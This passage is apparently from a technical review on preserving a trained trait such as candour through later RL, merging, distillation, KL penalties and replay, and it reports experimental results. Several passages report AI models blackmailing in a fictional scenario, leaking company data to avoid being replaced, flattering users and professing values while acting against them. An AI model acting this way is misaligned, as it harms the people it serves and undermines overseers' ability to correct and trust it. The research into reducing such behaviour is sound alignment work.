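Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got a more encouraging result. They trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment without RL, training on a large set of these texts cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. To test whether such gains survive RL, they made four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic supervised training. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents, then each was given a different second stage, which was generic training, harmlessness training, or training on questions about the model's values. They then gave all four the same RL, and the versions trained on the documents kept their advantage.

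| | Seawell and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | A Haiku-class Claude model |
| Trait training | 3,000 texts on compassion for animals | Constitutional documents, then supervised chat data |
| Later RL | 1,500 prompts on helpfulness or coding, scored by general reward models | Environments aimed at harmlessness |
| Measure | Judged answers to 30 questions | Tempting scenarios, questions about the constitution, and an automated audit |
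| Outcome | Large losses | Gains persisted |

The difference in later RL probably matters most. Anthropic chose environments likely to reduce misbehaviour, and even the version without constitutional documents became better aligned during the run, so the RL was reinforcing something close to the trait. In the Llama experiment, nothing rewarded compassion, and a reward model trained on human preferences may have penalised unrequested remarks about animals. A developer who trains candour first and then rewards user approval is closer to the Llama case.

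OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests an intermediate case, in which the later RL neither rewards the trait nor obviously opposes it. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on documents in which AIs misbehave, and gave a third neither set. All three then went through supervised training and RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

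On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the three models still ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on opposite documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. In agentic tests, average scores didn't differ significantly. The documents described fictional AIs, so the models may never have applied them to their own behaviour, in which case RL had little to erase.

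#### A little conflicting data

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much training data is needed to override what a model learned earlier. Their models assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules that never mentions cost or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. In new cases where the principles led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

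Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2%, with cases where the cheapest crew won contrary to the charter cut this figure to 13%. Yet in ordinary conversation the model could still describe the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before. A model that has lost its candour might likewise still describe itself as candid, so developers have to test its behaviour.

The conflicting examples came from the same task as the test, so they may have taught the model a rule for that task without changing its values elsewhere. But flattering replies to flawed plans could easily make up 2% of general chat data.

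A related experiment with a Gemma model compared supervised training with RL as the later stage. The training cases again didn't distinguish the two principles. After supervised training, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After RL without reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. Finding the lowest price is easier than applying several rules, so RL probably favours the simpler habit when both receive the same reward. In a model that reasoned before answering, the charter's effect was moderate before RL and slightly smaller after it. That model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

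#### Documents as preparation for trait training

Training on documents early may be more useful as preparation for trait training than as a replacement for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents explaining a set of intended values, then on conversations that demonstrated them. They tested whether the models would take harmful actions, such as leaking company data, to avoid being replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such actions fell from 68% to 5%. Training only on conversations, with written reasoning included, left it at 48%.

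No RL followed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the effect would persist through it. The documents mattered less as the number of conversations grew. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B approached zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. Li and colleagues caution that the method might not scale to heavy reasoning training.

### Forgetting and rigidity

Later RL can harm an earlier skill, and earlier RL can make a later skill harder to learn. Cai and colleagues call these problems forgetting and rigidity. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths and chat in both orders, using the same two datasets as their mixed runs. Each stage normally made two passes through its data, and "double" means four.

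| Training | Maths average | Chat average |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Equal mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Double chat only | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| Double chat, then maths | 61.6 | 47.2 |
| Double chat, then double maths | 60.0 | 40.3 |

Chat suffered more than maths, whether it was trained first or second. Maths training after chat lowered the chat score by 6.9 points, whereas chat training after maths lowered the maths score by 1.3. The skill trained second also ended below its specialist model, by 9.6 points for chat and 0.9 for maths.

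Cai and colleagues attribute the rigidity to maths training making the model's word choices less varied, so that it tries fewer kinds of reply when chat training begins. Chat training has the opposite effect, so the model explores more when it moves on to maths. They therefore recommend training first on whatever keeps replies varied.

The results only partly fit this explanation. About three quarters of the 9.6-point gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the mixed run also did unusually badly. On creative writing, the model that learned chat second slightly beat the chat specialist. Forgetting also depended on the length of the later stage. After double chat training, the normal amount of maths training lowered the chat score by 3.5 points, and twice that amount lowered it by 10.4.

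Despite these losses, both orders did at least as well as the equal mixture on both averages, for the same number of training steps. With a third stage for instruction following, however, both did worse than mixing. Training on chat, then maths, then instructions gave an overall average of 40.3, against 44.6 for mixing all three. Starting with maths instead gave 20.2, and the maths score fell to 0.9.

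A score that low suggests that the model stopped answering in a format the grader could read. In preliminary runs, Cai and colleagues saw maths scores drop sharply during chat training unless the earlier maths reward required a strict answer format. A developer who sees a sudden drop in scores should therefore read some answers before concluding that the model has lost the skill.

A chat reward differs from a character objective, but both score the manner of an answer. By analogy, candour could fade if it is trained before maths and be harder to teach if it is trained afterwards. Teaching it after maths would be harder still if the trait were rare, because a model with less varied replies would produce even fewer candid ones to reinforce.

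### Stages that help each other

Zhu and colleagues found that training on domains in stages can beat mixing them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with RL on maths, science, coding and logic, in that order, and compared it with a model trained on all four together. With LoRA, the average gain over the starting model was 8.1 points for staged training and 4.3 for mixed training. Full training narrowed the difference. On a wider set of six tests, the gains were 10.2 points for staged training and 8.9 for mixed, and for a 7-billion-parameter model they were 7.5 and 5.6.

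Forgetting was negligible. In the smaller fully trained model, accuracy on MATH500 was 87.8% after all four stages, compared with 87.4% for a model trained only on maths. By contrast, supervised training in stages left both models well below where they started.

The tasks help to explain the difference from Cai and colleagues' results. All of them had checkable answers, and training on one often improved performance on another. Maths training alone raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%. The starting model had also already been trained to reason at length, whereas Cai and colleagues' models had not. Candour training would probably help maths less than these tasks helped one another, but there is no obvious reason why maths training would reduce candour, so training them in separate stages may be fairly safe. These results are less reassuring about a stage that rewards user approval.

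### Training the trait last

If the trait comes last, no later stage can erode it. The open recipe for character training trains the trait last, and it hardly changed scores on common benchmarks. Similarly, when Cai and colleagues trained a model on maths and then chat, the chat stage reduced maths performance only slightly.

A final trait stage can still damage general abilities that nobody measures, and the model may learn the trait less well than it would have earlier in training. A KL penalty towards the finished general model limits the damage, as does mixing some general prompts into the trait stage. The developer also has to repeat the stage whenever the general model changes, which takes little compute if a few hundred steps are enough but much more if the trait needs long RL runs.

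### Merging separately trained models

Stages have to run one after another, but separate copies of a model can train at the same time. The developer then merges them by adding their weight changes to the original weights. For a candour copy and a general copy, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\,\Delta_{\text{trait}}+\Delta_{\text{gen}}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and each $\Delta$ is what one training run changed. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the trait. A developer can try $\lambda$ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and test each merged model without any more training, whereas changing the candour weight in a mixed run means training again.

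Zhu and colleagues' version, Parallel-RL, relies on their finding that RL updates from different reasoning tasks are nearly orthogonal. They tried five ways of merging fully trained specialists in maths, science, coding and logic, and the table shows three.

| Merging method | Share of specialists' performance kept, 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Add the changes | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| TIES | 97.4% | 97.8% |
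| Add the changes, then train briefly | 103.2% | 102.4% |

TIES discards the smallest parameter changes. Where specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. The brief extra training used 5% as many samples as the original runs. In the smaller model, leaving one specialist out of the merge lowered the score on that specialist's task by 7.1 points and hardly affected the other tasks, so the skills were largely separable.

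Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, found that models trained with RL merge better than models trained with supervision. They merged pairs of Llama-3.1-8B specialists in five tasks. With the TIES merging method, the average performance loss was 7.1% for RL and 19% for supervised training. Random weight changes of the same size did little harm, which suggests that the loss comes from conflict between tasks rather than from disturbing the weights in general.

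Merging can reduce performance, even with RL. Ren and colleagues' RL specialist lost 24% on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers when merged using TIES. Zhu and colleagues merged a specialist in the same kind of puzzle and lost very little, but their merge of maths with logic games, described earlier, was less successful.

Neither group merged a character trait. The public recipe for character training uses supervised and preference training, so personas made that way may merge less well than these RL specialists. Training on the model's own replies might help by making the weight change smaller. In Ren and colleagues' maths runs, the length of the total weight change was 6.5 with ordinary supervised training, 2.36 with supervised training on the model's own samples, and 0.78 with RL.

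Merging also can't resolve a real conflict between what the two copies learned. If the general copy learned to flatter would-be caterers and the candour copy learned to correct them, the merged model's behaviour depends on which change is stronger. Neither copy has learned to write replies that are both candid and well liked, which a mixed run could reward directly. A short mixed run after merging, like Zhu and colleagues' extra training, could teach this.

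### Distilling specialists into one model

A developer can also train the specialists separately and have a single student model imitate them. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V4, replacing the mixed RL stage with distillation. In one form of distillation, the student trains on answers that the specialists wrote. In another, the student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of the relevant specialist.

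Distillation probably has two advantages for character training. The developer can choose the teacher for each prompt, so a candour specialist can teach the student on flawed business plans without competing against a preference score. The student can also learn a trait it never shows, which GRPO can't reinforce. Even if all the student's replies to the food-van prompt are flattering, the specialist assigns different probabilities to the next word than the student does, such as a higher one to "but" after the opening compliment, and the student can learn from that difference.

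The student still has one set of parameters, so what it learns from the general teachers can also affect its answers to candour prompts and weaken the trait there. Distillation also copies a teacher's faults. The open recipe for character training distils only one persona at a time, so it doesn't show how well a persona is retained when the student also learns from teachers of maths, coding and chat.

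### Protecting the trait with a KL penalty

If general training has to follow trait training, a KL penalty can hold the model near its earlier behaviour. The reference model has to be the model as it was after trait training, since a penalty towards the original model would train the trait out again. Cai and colleagues follow the standard practice of resetting the reference at the start of each stage.

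The penalty can't fully protect a trait that the general reward opposes. Suppose the reference model is candid with probability $q$, and the general reward gives a flattering reply $\Delta$ more than a candid one. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is candid with probability $p$, where

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

If a model is candid 80% of the time and the reward favours flattery by 0.5, candour settles at 76% with a penalty weight of $\beta=2$, 60% with $\beta=0.5$ and 3% with $\beta=0.1$. A penalty strong enough to preserve the trait would also prevent the model from learning much else from that reward.

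A penalty works better against accidental drift, where the trait does not affect the general reward. But it limits drift only on the prompts where the developer computes it, so a penalty on coding prompts does nothing directly for replies about business plans. The developer can add candour prompts without needing a judge, because the penalty only compares the model's probabilities with those of the reference model. Azarbal and colleagues applied their KL penalty to alignment examples in the same way.

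Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, offer some evidence that such penalties stabilise a persona. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems with six training objectives, then measured how often it gave answers typical of narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. Up to 200,000 training tokens, most changes were within the margin of error. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, ordinary supervised training had raised these traits most, and DPO had also raised them clearly.

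Two objectives, supervised training with a KL penalty and ORPO, produced almost no drift at any length. ORPO trains a model to imitate good answers and to prefer them to bad ones. Its pairs contrasted safe and unsafe answers, so safety training may explain part of its result. However, DPO training also included unsafe answers, and it didn't prevent the drift.

These results come from supervised and preference training. They show that unwanted traits didn't grow, but not whether a deliberately trained trait would survive RL. The penalty also didn't protect everything. Averaged over all training lengths, the maths models trained with it gave in to 11.5% of attempts to bypass their safety training, compared with 8.5% for ordinary supervised training.

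### Replaying trait data

Replay keeps some trait prompts in the later general training. This makes the later stage a mixed run with a small trait share, but the model has already learned the trait, so the training only has to maintain it. The developer can score new replies with the candour judge or train the model to imitate saved candid replies. Scoring new replies has the advantage that the reward acts on the current model's mistakes.

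With GRPO, replay has little effect until the trait begins to weaken. If the model is candid 98% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight replies are entirely candid and provide no training signal for candour. If candour falls to 80%, only 17% of groups are entirely candid, and most replayed prompts train the model back towards candour. This correction fails if candour collapses so quickly that almost every group contains only flattery, so the developer has to include replay from the start of the later stage.

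Baines and colleagues' results suggest that replaying even a few examples that favour the trait late in training may do more than adding many documents early. In their experiments, the mix of examples in the final fine-tuning affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of earlier midtraining did. But when they combined 10% of examples favouring the charter with 10% favouring profit, both motives weakened, so replay may not fully cancel data that oppose the trait. Seawell and colleagues list replay among the remedies they haven't tested.

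The replayed prompts need as much variety as the original trait data, because Azarbal and colleagues showed in experiments that a narrow set protects behaviour poorly outside the situations it covers. Building the trait into some of the general prompts, as Oh and colleagues did with personas, would help cover the situations where later training could erode it.

### Choosing an order

The best order depends mainly on whether the general objectives oppose the trait, and on how often the model already shows it.

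| Situation | Arrangement to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The general objectives are maths, coding or other tasks with checkable answers | Separate stages, in either order | A long later stage may slowly erode the trait |
| A user-preference reward opposes the trait | Preference training first and the trait last, or a mixed run that gives the trait priority | The final stage may undo useful parts of the preference training |
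| The model almost never shows the trait | Documents or supervised examples of the trait first, then general RL with replay | The model may describe the trait without acting on it |
| Several products need different characters but the same abilities | Train the characters apart from the general model and merge them | Merging is untested on character in these studies |
| The trait has to appear while the model does general work, such as pointing out a bad design in a coding request | A mixed run with trait rewards on general prompts | The general rewards may outweigh the trait reward |

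A short experiment can show whether separate stages are safe. The developer takes the trait-only model, trains it on the general objectives alone for a few hundred steps, and tests the trait at regular intervals. If candour falls from 80% to 78% and levels off, the later stage may need only a final check. If it falls to 65% but then holds with 5% replay, replay is probably enough. If it keeps falling despite replay, one of the general rewards is probably opposing the trait, and the developer should fix that reward or move the trait training to the end. The experiment should include every general reward planned for the real run, because a model that stays candid through maths training may still lose its candour when it is rewarded for user approval.
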